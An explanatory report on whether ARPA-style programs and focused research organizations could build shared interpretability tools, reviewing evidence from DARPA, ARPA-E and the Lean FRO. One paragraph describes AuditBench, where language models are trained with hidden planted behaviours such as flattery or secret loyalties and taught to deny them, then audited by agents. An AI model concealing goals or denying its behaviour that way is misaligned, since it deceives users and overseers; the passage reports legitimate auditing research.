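# ARPA-style programs and focused research organizations as models for interpretability research

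## What shared tools does interpretability need, and why might nobody build them?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why trained models behave as they do, mainly by studying the computations inside them. Much of this work depends on shared tools: lists of what the parts of a model's computation represent, practice models whose workings are already known, software, and access to large models. These tools can be expensive to build and maintain. ARPA-style programs, which come from American defence research, and focused research organizations, an idea from the early 2020s, are two ways to run a technical project with a fixed goal and end.

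### What goes on inside a model

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. A language model takes in text and guesses the next word. The text is converted to numbers, each layer of the network turns those numbers into new ones, and the last layer gives a score to every word that might follow. The numbers each layer computes are called activations. Training starts with random parameters and gradually adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text, to improve the model's guesses.

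Developers therefore design the training, not the mechanism it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanism either. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase to describe these systems as "grown more than they are built". Someone with the parameters can read every number in the computation exactly and still have no idea why the model produced one word rather than another.

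To an interpretability researcher, explaining a model's output means describing the steps between the input and the output. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers could trace how a pattern for Dallas set off a pattern for Texas, which together with "capital" set off Austin. A person would not always guess the steps. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small network trained on clock arithmetic that learned a method using Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* classes any research that aims to understand the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour as interpretability.

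Unlike that 2026 paper, Sharkey and colleagues set a standard for success. They say that knowing the mechanism should let a researcher predict the model's behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or achieve a practical goal, such as spotting dangerous reasoning or editing the model.

A neuron is one number in a layer's activations. Some neurons have a clear meaning. Amodei recounts that researchers found a neuron for cars in image models that drew on neurons for wheels. But most neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, as a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a direction or pattern that appears to stand for something.

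### A dictionary, a testbed and a piece of software

A feature dictionary is a learned list of the features in one model. The best-known example comes from Anthropic, where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a long list. Their longest list had about 34 million entries. One entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the team trained the dictionary on text alone. When Anthropic artificially amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. The list was far from clean, since roughly 65% of its entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). It was also far from complete, if Amodei is right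 that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

Templeton and colleagues also concede that they have no gold-standard way to judge a dictionary's quality. A testbed partly solves this, because its builders already know the answers and can compare tools by how often they lead to them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models, each given one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained not to admit it. An AI agent questions a model using a given tool, then submits ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to the model's internals, raised that to 58%, while sparse autoencoders added little.

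A simpler shared tool is software for reading and changing a model's activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates such software on a model that has to continue the words "The truth is the". A few lines of code set three neurons in one layer to a high value, and the output flips in meaning, for example from "truth" to "lie". Researchers write such experiments with the NNsight library. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models loaded on shared machines and runs the experiments that researchers send in. Sharing matters because large models need so much memory. One with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

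### The argument for a gap

If these tools help so many people, somebody ought to be glad to build them. The reason to doubt it is an argument about incentives, which Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, made about science in general. For interpretability it runs roughly as follows:

1. Good tools cost more than most academic groups can spend.
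2. Universities reward papers, and academics work in small teams, so a long engineering project with little to publish does little for a career.
3. A start-up must earn from what it builds, and it cannot easily charge for something that anybody may copy.
4. AI companies have the money and the largest models, but they serve their own needs.
5. Tools that are costly, dull to publish and useful to all may therefore go unbuilt.

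Economists call such a tool a public good because many people can use it without using it up, and its maker cannot easily keep anyone out. Economic theory implies that a seller will struggle to charge for a public good. The claims about costs, careers, customers and company priorities are empirical, and any of them could be false for interpretability even if it holds for another field, such as brain mapping. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that no government or charity already provides such tools.

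There is fairly good evidence on what large dictionaries cost to build. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of open dictionaries and related tools for the company's Gemma 3 models, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller effort at the Chinese company Alibaba, which used 14 GPUs and covered three small models, the largest of them only in its first nine layers. By comparison, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Labeling the features adds to the expense. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025)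 lists paid calls to commercial models, which write and check the labels, among the costs that hold academics back. *eDIF* (2025), which describes a European counterpart to NDIF, points out that even running a large open-weight model can be too expensive, although anyone can download its parameters for free.

The shortage may have affected which models academics study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those written since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much stronger open-weight models already existed. This finding reflects the field as of 2024, and researchers may also have chosen small models because they are easier to analyze.

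Other evidence weakens the cost claim. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no strong correlation between computing resources and whether the research environment was academic or industrial. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because published work cannot reveal the projects that nobody could afford to start. Amodei thinks that many parts of interpretability don't need huge computing resources. Some public help also exists. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Cost seems to be a real obstacle to building dictionaries for large models, but a much smaller one to building a modest testbed or a software library.

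The evidence for the claim about academic careers comes from outside interpretability. *From Papers to Progress* (2026), which deals with software engineering research, states that everyone gains from better infrastructure, but building it may bring neither a paper at a leading venue nor credit toward promotion. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) linked about 140,000 research articles to the code behind them and compared authors by h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. After adjusting for how many papers each author had published, they found that authors who contributed code to every one of their papers had an h-index about 62% lower than authors who never did.

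Senior researchers have had longer to collect citations and tend to leave the programming to others, which would produce much the same pattern, so this doesn't show that writing code lowers a researcher's h-index. Among first authors, those who coded occasionally had a higher h-index than those who never coded. Brown and colleagues also found that 28.6% of the papers in a filtered sample had a code contributor whom they could not match to any author. When they checked 200 such people by hand, only 39% were clearly non-authors, and about 30% were authors whom the matching had missed.

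NNsight and NDIF are a counterexample, since a university-led team at Northeastern built them and published a paper about them. Perhaps building a tool is publishable often enough, and the trouble starts afterwards. It is hard to write a second paper about maintaining the same library, and *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) reports that academic software often stops working once its developers change jobs or its maintenance funding ends.

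The case against start-ups has less evidence behind it. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick argue that venture capital and industry have poor incentives to make broadly accessible research tools, but they offer no measurements to support this. They founded Convergent Research, the non-profit that launches focused research organizations, so they know the field but also have a stake in the answer. *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations* (2023), a blog post, argues instead that most research is not too basic to sell, and that start-ups could profitably do much of the work now done in academic labs.

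For interpretability, the dispute is over whether these tools are public goods. A dictionary is a file that its maker can keep private, license or charge for by the query, and it becomes a public good only if it is released. The main doubt is therefore about who would buy it. Academics without a cloud budget can't pay much. A bank that must by law explain its mortgage decisions might pay well, but it would want a different product from the one a researcher studying deception needs. Still, the two markets can overlap. For example, the sparse autoencoders that Sheshadri and colleagues tested came from Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

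The charge that AI companies look after their own interests has some merit. Templeton and colleagues left out the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some of their graphs, explaining that the model is proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders could do little with the dictionary anyway without the model's parameters. Amodei urges academics to join the field and says in the same essay that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

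That claim is false as stated, though a narrower version holds. Google DeepMind gave away its dictionaries, and most of the team behind *AuditBench* belonged to Anthropic or its fellows program. But Google DeepMind and Alibaba made dictionaries for their own open-weight models, and none of these releases lets outsiders study the internals of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Outsiders also have no say in which models a company covers next, or whether it keeps releasing tools at all.

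### Two forms that might fill it

An ARPA-style program, named after the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, is a time-limited set of research projects that one program manager designs, selects and manages toward a technical goal. The manager is an expert who serves a fixed term and pays outside universities, companies or laboratories (the performers) to do the work. If a performer misses a milestone, a result due by a set date, the manager can change or end its funding.

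A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit start-up with a full-time team and a limited life, set up to build one research tool or dataset as a public good. Marblestone and Gamick looked for projects that would take 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years.

An ARPA-style program or a focused research organization could fund engineering that leads to neither a paper nor a profit. But both are temporary, while software needs upkeep for as long as people use it, and a dictionary describes only one model, so new models need new dictionaries. Both also work best when people can define success in advance, which is easier for software than for understanding a model. It is an open question which of these tools, if any, suit each form.

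## How does an ARPA-style program work, and how good is the evidence for it?

The ARPA-style program is the older of the two forms. The US Department of Defense founded ARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and later renamed it DARPA. As of 2018, the agency had about $3 billion a year for outside research and roughly 100 program managers, according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018). DARPA is best known for helping develop the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft, but it has also funded AI research, including a program called Explainable AI. The best evidence about the model comes from ARPA-E, which the US Department of Energy has run since 2009. ARPA-E has given researchers access to its internal records, which DARPA has rarely done.

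### One manager's term

Program managers usually come from a university, a company or another government body and stay for three to five years. DARPA (2016) reports that it prints each manager's leaving date on their ID badge. Joshua Elliott, a physicist who managed programs there from 2017 to 2023, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that the biggest part of the job interview was a practice pitch. He estimates that nine times out of ten, new managers end up running a modified version of what they pitched, or something else entirely.

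The manager first has to find a problem that matters and that nobody else is tackling. In *Program Management at DARPA*, Jackel (2019) describes how he did this. He knew machine learning but had no direct experience of robotics. DARPA gave him two robotics programs that were about to end, and he spent six months watching field tests and asking questions. He then proposed three new programs that would use machine learning to overcome the limits he had seen in the robots.

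Managers also visit laboratories, talk to the people who might use the result, and hold workshops, partly to introduce researchers who would not otherwise meet. At ARPA-E, which calls its managers program directors, this stage can take up to 18 months of a 36-month contract, so each director typically creates one program.

Next comes the pitch. At DARPA the agency's director and deputy director make the final decision. George Heilmeier, the director from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions that anyone proposing a program should be able to answer, and managers were still using them four decades later. Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs*, list eight, which ask roughly the following:

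1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will reveal whether it has succeeded?

The last question is the one that leads to milestones, because it makes the manager decide at the start what would count as failure.

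Once the director agrees, DARPA publishes a call for proposals. Jackel typically received five to ten times as many proposals as he could fund, perhaps a hundred in all. He and a handful of other government employees read and ranked them, and the director funded them in order until the money ran out. DARPA later began to ask for short outlines first, which spares researchers from writing long proposals that have little chance of being funded.

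A program often needs several kinds of team. One of Elliott's programs aimed to build AI that could coach small groups of people. Some teams built the AI agents, others contributed psychology and social science, and one team built the test environment and ran all the evaluations. An interpretability program could likewise have one team build a tool and another score it.

After a kickoff meeting, performers report on their progress every quarter. Elliott also held in-person meetings every six months, with as many as 200 people, and working-group calls five times a week. Senior management watched him much less closely, and both he and Jackel describe being reviewed about once a year.

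Managers can change a project's milestones, budget or deadlines as they learn more. Elliott had spent $10–12 million over four years on a system for finding causal knowledge in text when large language models overtook it. He replaced the system with a fine-tuned language model, which on the first attempt worked just as well and in some cases much better. He calls this his own technical failure because he had not foreseen how fast the field would move. A manager of an interpretability program would face the same risk.

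Sometimes the agency stops work on a project altogether. DARPA's ALASA program aimed to launch small satellites cheaply from aircraft, using a new fuel that needed no separate oxidizer. The fuel proved dangerously volatile in tests, and commercial companies were making their own progress toward cheaper launches. DARPA ended development of the launch vehicle in late 2015. When DARPA ends a contract early, it pays for the work already done and asks for a final report.

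If a program succeeds, the manager still has to find someone to take over the result, a step known as transition. Stealth aircraft nearly failed at this step. Heilmeier refused to build a full-size prototype without the support of the Air Force, which saw little use for a plane that gave up so much performance to avoid radar. Senior officials eventually struck a deal in which the Air Force backed the project as long as the money did not come from its existing programs, especially the F-16 fighter. The prototype led to the F-117A.

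### Four elements and a target

Azoulay and colleagues break the model down into a flexible organization, bottom-up program design, discretion in selecting projects, and active management.

Flexibility here means that the agency answers directly to the top of its department, has few layers of management, and can hire people and sign contracts without many of the usual government rules. A DARPA manager can get millions of dollars to a researcher practically overnight. Bottom-up design means that program ideas come from the managers. ARPA-E might hire a geologist hoping for a program on geothermal energy, but the geologist is then fairly free to pursue something else.

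ARPA-E's GRIDS program, which began in 2010, illustrates how a manager can turn a broad aim into a target. The aim was to make storing electricity for the power grid much cheaper. To get funding, a team had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The program was open to many kinds of storage, and the manager could judge them all by this one number. A projection is a weaker test than a working product at that price. Azoulay and colleagues add that the figure became the industry's cost benchmark, but the evidence they cite is an article about one battery company.

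Discretion means managers choose the projects themselves. They may ask outside experts for advice but don't have to follow it. Under active management, the agency also keeps control of projects after awarding the money, whereas most public funders leave researchers to run their own.

Azoulay and colleagues argue that these elements work best together, because each relies on a talented and independent manager. Managers who design their own program will probably expect to choose its projects, and will be better prepared to do so. If they choose risky projects, they need the power to stop the ones that go badly, or the agency will pay in full for every project that fails. They can only tell whether a project is going badly if the program has a clear target. An agency that copied the discretion but not the active management might therefore do worse than one that copied both.

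This is a plausible hypothesis. It comes from research on manufacturing, where economists found that some practices raise each other's value, but Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had explored these interactions for research programs. A proper test would need agencies that adopted different combinations of practices. Two of the four researchers also sat on the committee that produced *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, and the other two were consultants to it. The committee was more cautious. It named an empowering director, empowered managers and active management as ARPA-E's defining features, but warned that they are neither sufficient nor necessary for success.

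There is also some evidence against close control. Azoulay and two other colleagues had earlier compared biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who are free to change direction, with similar scientists whose government grants came with predefined aims. The Howard Hughes researchers published more high-impact papers. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues reply that in an ARPA-style program the manager does the exploring, by picking the area and funding several approaches. They also limit the model to problems with a measurable mission, a young technology and obstacles on the way to market. The trade-off between control and freedom remains, though, for work whose best direction only becomes clear along the way.

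### Loose and strict milestones at DARPA

DARPA has shifted repeatedly between loose and tight management. In the 1960s managers had a lot of autonomy, and the agency relied on broad calls for proposals and on backing the right people. During the Vietnam War it moved toward military applications, and Congress began requiring military research to have a direct link to a specific military function. Heilmeier then put more weight on milestones and go/no-go reviews. The agency loosened its management again in the 1990s. From 2001 to 2008 its director Tony Tether returned to strict deadlines and ended projects that missed a go/no-go milestone. Performers had to report every quarter throughout.

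Both styles have a famous success. The early work on the internet dates from the loosely managed 1960s, and the stealth prototype from Heilmeier's stricter years. It is hard to credit either style for these successes, because the agency's goals and the state of technology were changing too. Claims that "the ARPA model" works are also hard to assess, because the name covers quite different ways of running a program.

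Strict go/no-go milestones may have affected who took part. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's funding that went to academic researchers fell by half, although the total stayed level. The milestones are only one possible reason, because Tether also moved the agency toward applied military work. A similar drop could hurt interpretability research, where university teams built some of the existing shared software.

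### What happened to ARPA-E's projects

ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal but lets the manager ignore the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the projects that managers chose with the ones that reviewers would have chosen. It covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, most with two to four reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. If a program funded nine proposals, for example, the study counted how many of them were not among the nine with the highest average scores.

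Of 165 projects finished by the end of 2015, 55% were below it. Random choice would have put about 69% there, so the managers partly agreed with the reviewers. Among proposals with the same average score, managers tended to pick those on which reviewers disagreed. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, and a hostile one did not seem to hurt it much. Managers also favored proposals that a reviewer had called "creative".

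Goldstein and Kearney then checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or some progress toward the market, such as private investment. They adjusted for the program, the size of the award and the type of organization. Projects whose average score fell below the line did about as well as the rest, but the estimates are imprecise. The low-scoring projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a standard error of 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a deficit of about 20 points to an advantage of about 9.

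When Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead, the projects below the line were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This was one of 15 comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

A more basic limit is that nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down would have achieved, because they never became ARPA-E projects. The study is good evidence that managers used their freedom, and some evidence that this did no great harm in the short run, but it does not establish that managers choose better than reviewers. It also could not have detected the rare, huge successes that ARPA-E exists to find, because those may take decades. Kearney is an investor at a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies.

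An earlier paper, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that managers often changed projects after selection, especially the timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Azoulay and colleagues, citing a draft on the same subject, report that projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early, but they give no rate. Managers still extended projects more often than they cut them. In the sample of 165, the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.1 million to $2.4 million.

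Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney take this as a sign that active management limits the damage from risky bets. The result fits that view, since a good manager would cut the projects with the worst prospects. But a sudden budget cut may also disrupt a team's work and reduce its output.

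*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E funding in 2010 with rejected applicants and with other clean-technology start-ups. The winners patented at twice the rate of similar firms, according to UMass Amherst, where two of the researchers worked. The study measured business success by venture capital funding, survival, and being bought or listed on a stock exchange. On these measures, the winners did better than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-technology start-ups.

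With 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an ARPA-E spokesperson also objected that the study left out start-ups that grew from university research funded by ARPA-E. The comparison with rejected applicants has a weakness too, because if managers are any good at choosing, the winners would have done better even without the grant.

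The same problem affects the newest evidence, a second National Academies evaluation of ARPA-E published in August 2026. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that companies with an award went on to gain more patents and follow-on funding than applicants without one. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) puts the totals at more than $4.2 billion for over 1,700 projects, and at least 173 new companies, which raised a further $15.2 billion from private equity investors.

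These are large sums for an agency whose annual budget has ranged from about $200 million to $450 million. But some of those companies would have existed, and raised money, without ARPA-E. Grist also reports a finding that about 40% of grants led other companies to follow with similar technology. If that is right, comparing grant winners with rejected applicants would miss part of the benefit, because competitors also gain.

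Congress requested the evaluation and ARPA-E paid for it. The National Academies (2026) disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. One advises an investor in companies with ARPA-E funding, and the other oversees employees with ARPA-E funding. The praise comes from people close to the agency, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Managers and their former employers

One risk of giving managers discretion is that they will fund their friends. In a preliminary paper, *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) used freedom-of-information requests to get records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019. They found that recipients got about 28% more money per year if a manager of one of their grants had worked or studied there.

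Ebrahimi and colleagues consider three explanations. Managers may favor their old employers, pick organizations with a good public record, or know things about an old employer that outsiders don't. Connected recipients went on to apply for more patents, and those patents drew more citations, even after adjusting for earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding. The effect came mostly from managers with a background in industry. Projects that were already under way when the connection appeared did no better than the rest, which suggests that connected organizations are not simply better at everything. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that inside knowledge outweighs any favoritism.

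That conclusion is too strong. Connected recipients had more money, which could produce more patents, and the main comparison does not adjust for grant size. The patent data are also rough. The average recipient had applied for 654 patents, and Ebrahimi and colleagues linked patents to projects by matching industry codes, so they could easily count patents unrelated to DARPA. Favoritism and inside knowledge can also occur together, because a manager can overpay a former employer who is good at the work.

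However, the 20 largest recipients received about half of the money, and the connected organizations among them were no better at innovating than the average recipient outside the top 20. The advantage of a connection was clearest for private companies, which tend to be smaller and disclose less about themselves.

Interpretability is a fairly small field, so a qualified manager would probably have worked or studied with several likely applicants. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few candidates who understand the subject. A program could instead copy ARPA-E's rule for individual conflicts, under which another manager handles the proposal and runs the project if it is funded.

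### How often do programs succeed?

Benjamin Reinhardt, who has worked with Elliott on training future program managers, estimated in a 2020 essay that only 5 to 10 of every 100 DARPA programs produce transformative research, and that 10% of projects end early. People often quote the first figure, but the passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* doesn't list the programs or define "transformative". The figure may be about right, but without that information it is best treated as an informed guess.

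If the guess that each program has a 5–10% chance of a transformative result is correct, and programs succeed independently of each other, an agency that runs ten programs has a 40–65% chance of at least one such result. The usual defense of ARPA-style funding is that one success on the scale of the internet justifies many failures. That defense therefore applies much better to a large agency than to a single interpretability program, which would need to be useful even if it produced no transformative result.

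Most programs may well meet that lower standard. Elliott says that very few fail completely, because even those that miss their original goal often advance their field. He and Reinhardt can both be right, but then the success rate depends almost entirely on how success is defined. An agency can choose whichever definition suits it after the fact.

The stories people tell about DARPA are also a biased sample. Cheney and Van Atta concede that the nine cases they studied were the ones with readily available information, often because they knew the people involved or someone had already written about the program. They point out that DARPA, like most organizations, publicizes its successes more than its failures. Several managers they interviewed thought their own program was atypical.

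DARPA's description of itself has the same problem. In one story, an engineer claimed that a new kind of armor would make military vehicles five times better at surviving roadside bombs. The agency's experts called the idea crazy and advised against it. DARPA paid for it anyway and got a tenfold improvement. The story would be stronger evidence if DARPA also reported how often it ignored its experts and they turned out to be right.

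DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, tried to develop machine intelligence and failed. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote an account of the initiative after gaining access to DARPA's internal archives. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of no other academics who had ever had such access, so the program that outsiders could study most closely was one that missed its main goal. This is a single case, and the goal was enormous. Roland and Shiman also stress what DARPA did well, such as connecting researchers with each other and taking neglected military ideas as far as a proof of concept. Still, the case suggests that open archives would contain more disappointments than the agency's own histories.

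### Talent, accountability and handover

A model that gives managers so much power depends heavily on who they are. Stefanie Tompkins, then the head of one of DARPA's offices, said about 30% of new managers are "amazing", but nobody can tell in advance which ones. A large agency can accept those odds. Elliott thinks DARPA too often assumes that smart people with big budgets will do great things and that the institution can neglect its own processes.

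The job can also distort a manager's judgment. Jackel's predecessor warned him that people who depended on him for money would treat him like a king. Jackel found that he suddenly had many new friends and nobody contradicted him.

The 2026 evaluation of ARPA-E found that the agency had shifted its hiring over time toward people late in their careers and from national laboratories, and away from those who had worked only in industry. A large majority of its managers had never had a role at a start-up. The evaluation committee recommended that ARPA-E actively recruit people with a wider range of backgrounds and reward them for taking risks.

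Accountability is weak, almost by design. The director answers to Congress, but managers leave after a few years, and a failed program need not affect their next job. The main check on them is their reputation among other researchers. DARPA also wants to reward ambitious failures. It tested a hypersonic glider in 2010 and again in 2011, and both flights ended after about nine minutes, though the first was supposed to last 30. DARPA named the program's manager its Program Manager of the Year for 2011. The award makes sense if the agency wants people to take risks, and engineers may have learned a lot from the flights. But it is hard for outsiders to tell a good failure from a bad one.

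Transition is probably the hardest part. DARPA manager Matt Hepburn said a technology can take five or ten years to reach the military or the market, by which time the manager who started the program has usually left. Elliott adds that transition takes patience with bureaucracy, a different skill from inventing a program. DARPA at least has a well-funded customer in the same department, but ARPA-E doesn't, and it created a team to help its performers reach the market. The 2017 evaluation said the agency should rethink this effort.

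Goldstein and colleagues concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the problem for start-ups within 10 to 15 years of their founding. The SCALEUP program helps earlier winners commercialize their technology. The 2026 committee wants Congress to triple the program's funding, from about $40 million to $120 million a year, because companies at that stage have few other sources of money.

For a battery, a successful handover means a company makes and sells it. An interpretability program manager would more often have to find someone to maintain a free tool before the term ends.

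## How does a focused research organization work, and what have the first ones delivered?

A focused research organization (FRO) faces the same handover problem as an ARPA-style program, but it builds the tool with its own staff. Adam Marblestone and a colleague published the first blueprint for FROs in 2020, according to an interview by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A year later he and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, and by fall 2025 they had launched almost a dozen FROs.

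### One team, one tool and an end date

An FRO usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff, costs $20–50 million and lasts three to seven years. This size follows from the kind of gap it should fill. Marblestone and Gamick looked for missing tools that need sustained engineering by a mixed team but can be finished on a limited budget. Such projects are far smaller than the Human Genome Project and far larger than a typical lab project. Marblestone and Gamick guess that science currently has 100 to 200 of these gaps, and they think most research doesn't need an FRO.

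The end date keeps the team on its original task. FAS proposed fixed lifetimes for this reason in an early policy blueprint. Under the blueprint, an FRO would define its end point in advance, release or license its inventions when it closed, and support departing staff. Convergent also urges each FRO to plan early for a foundation, government body or company to take over its work long term. A company makes sense if customers will pay for the tool, while a foundation is a better fit for free software that many people improve together.

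Published budgets for FROs differ. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a 2022 proposal in *Nature* by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, aimed FROs at "mid-scale" projects that universities, investors and government laboratories leave alone. A year later, *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations* put the planned budget at $20–100 million over five years. In 2025, Marblestone and Gamick gave a range with a ceiling of $50 million and a less definite duration. They say they have used that range since their first launches, so the planned budget may not have shrunk. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, a newsletter article, says FROs typically start with $50–100 million, but also reports that Convergent has put $400 million into a dozen of them. That averages about $33 million each, so the lower 2025 range looks closer to the truth.

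The manager of an ARPA-style program steers outside teams through their contracts, while the head of an FRO can move an engineer from one task to another without a proposal. But because an FRO has only one team, it usually tests its own product and has to notice for itself when it has picked the wrong approach. A program can fund rival approaches, drop the ones that do worse, and pay one team to test what another has built.

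Convergent, the parent non-profit of its FROs, provides some outside supervision. It sits on their boards, deals with funders on their behalf, and helps reorganize the leadership when a project is in trouble.

### Milestones that move

Many early FRO proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing specific, numerical goals into a contract years ahead. Marblestone and Gamick report that this did not work well, because teams could rarely forecast the right milestones that far ahead and learned most from hands-on failure. Convergent now prefers a fixed overall aim, intermediate goals that are specific but can change, and short-term plans that the team redraws several times a year. It keeps go/no-go points, which test whether the project's premise still holds and may justify closing the project early.

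Borrowing start-ups' measures of success did not solve the problem either, because revenue and funding rounds are weak evidence that a scientific instrument works.

ARPA-E's managers also revised milestones often, so the contrast with ARPA-style programs is smaller than it sounds. But an ARPA performer needs the manager's consent to change milestones, while an FRO largely revises its own short-term plans. A team that can change its goals several times a year can look on track indefinitely, so the go/no-go points are the real test. Marblestone and Gamick give no example of an FRO that closed because it failed one.

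Recruitment went better than feared. Scientists were willing to give up some academic freedom, and FROs have hired former department chairs and people who helped found corporate research labs. But FROs struggle to match what large technology companies pay for some of the best-paid positions. This could be the main recruiting problem for an interpretability FRO, since AI companies want the same people.

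Some founders found it harder to manage a fast-growing team. They had to make big decisions quickly and release work that still felt imperfect, which graduate school rarely teaches. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience.

Raising more money halfway through is especially hard for an FRO, because the team cannot easily slow down while it looks for donors. Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start, ideally from several funders. It also wants ways to start small, with just enough money to find out whether a full-sized FRO is practical. These two approaches conflict, because full funding protects the team but leaves donors less able to stop a project whose premise turns out to be wrong.

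Marblestone and Gamick also learned that a working prototype is not enough, because a tool speeds up research only if people use it. An FRO therefore has to do something like product development and build relationships outside the organization. Each FRO now has a committee of experts who advise on spreading its results. Partnerships can also save time: Forest Neurotech, an FRO that works on brain-computer interfaces, saved months of work by getting early access to another company's ultrasound chip.

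### The Lean FRO

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a core of about 8,000 lines of code, accepts or rejects every proof. Lean is free and open-source, and much of its value comes from Mathlib, a library of checked mathematics that volunteers write. This makes the Lean FRO the closest parallel to an organization that would maintain shared interpretability software.

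Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. For several years Sebastian Ullrich, who began as a visiting master's student, was the only other person adding code to it. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura recalls that the two were writing papers while a growing community began to expect a better product. The Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023), a grant description, says that academic incentives are poorly suited to such work. De Moura and Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023, and it has a five-year mission, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*.

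Four of its gifts have a published size:

- about $2 million from the Sloan Foundation in 2023
- $5 million from Simons Foundation International
- $5 million in July 2025 from Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets
- $300,000 in 2026 from a start-up whose AI model relies on Lean, which it announced in Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*

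In July 2026 Amazon made the largest donation in the FRO's history but did not disclose the amount. It must exceed $5 million, so the FRO's total funding is at least $17 million. That is near the low end of the usual range for an FRO, which is unsurprising for a project that needs no laboratory.

The Lean FRO publishes its plans, so outsiders can compare them with what it later shipped. For its second year, which ended in July 2025, it promised a module system, parallel processing, a reference manual and a tool called grind that fills in routine steps of a proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *The State of Lean* that all four exist. The module system cut the memory needed to open Mathlib from 6 to 3 gigabytes. Grind arrived in August 2025, a month late, and by January 2026 it appeared more than 2,800 times in Mathlib.

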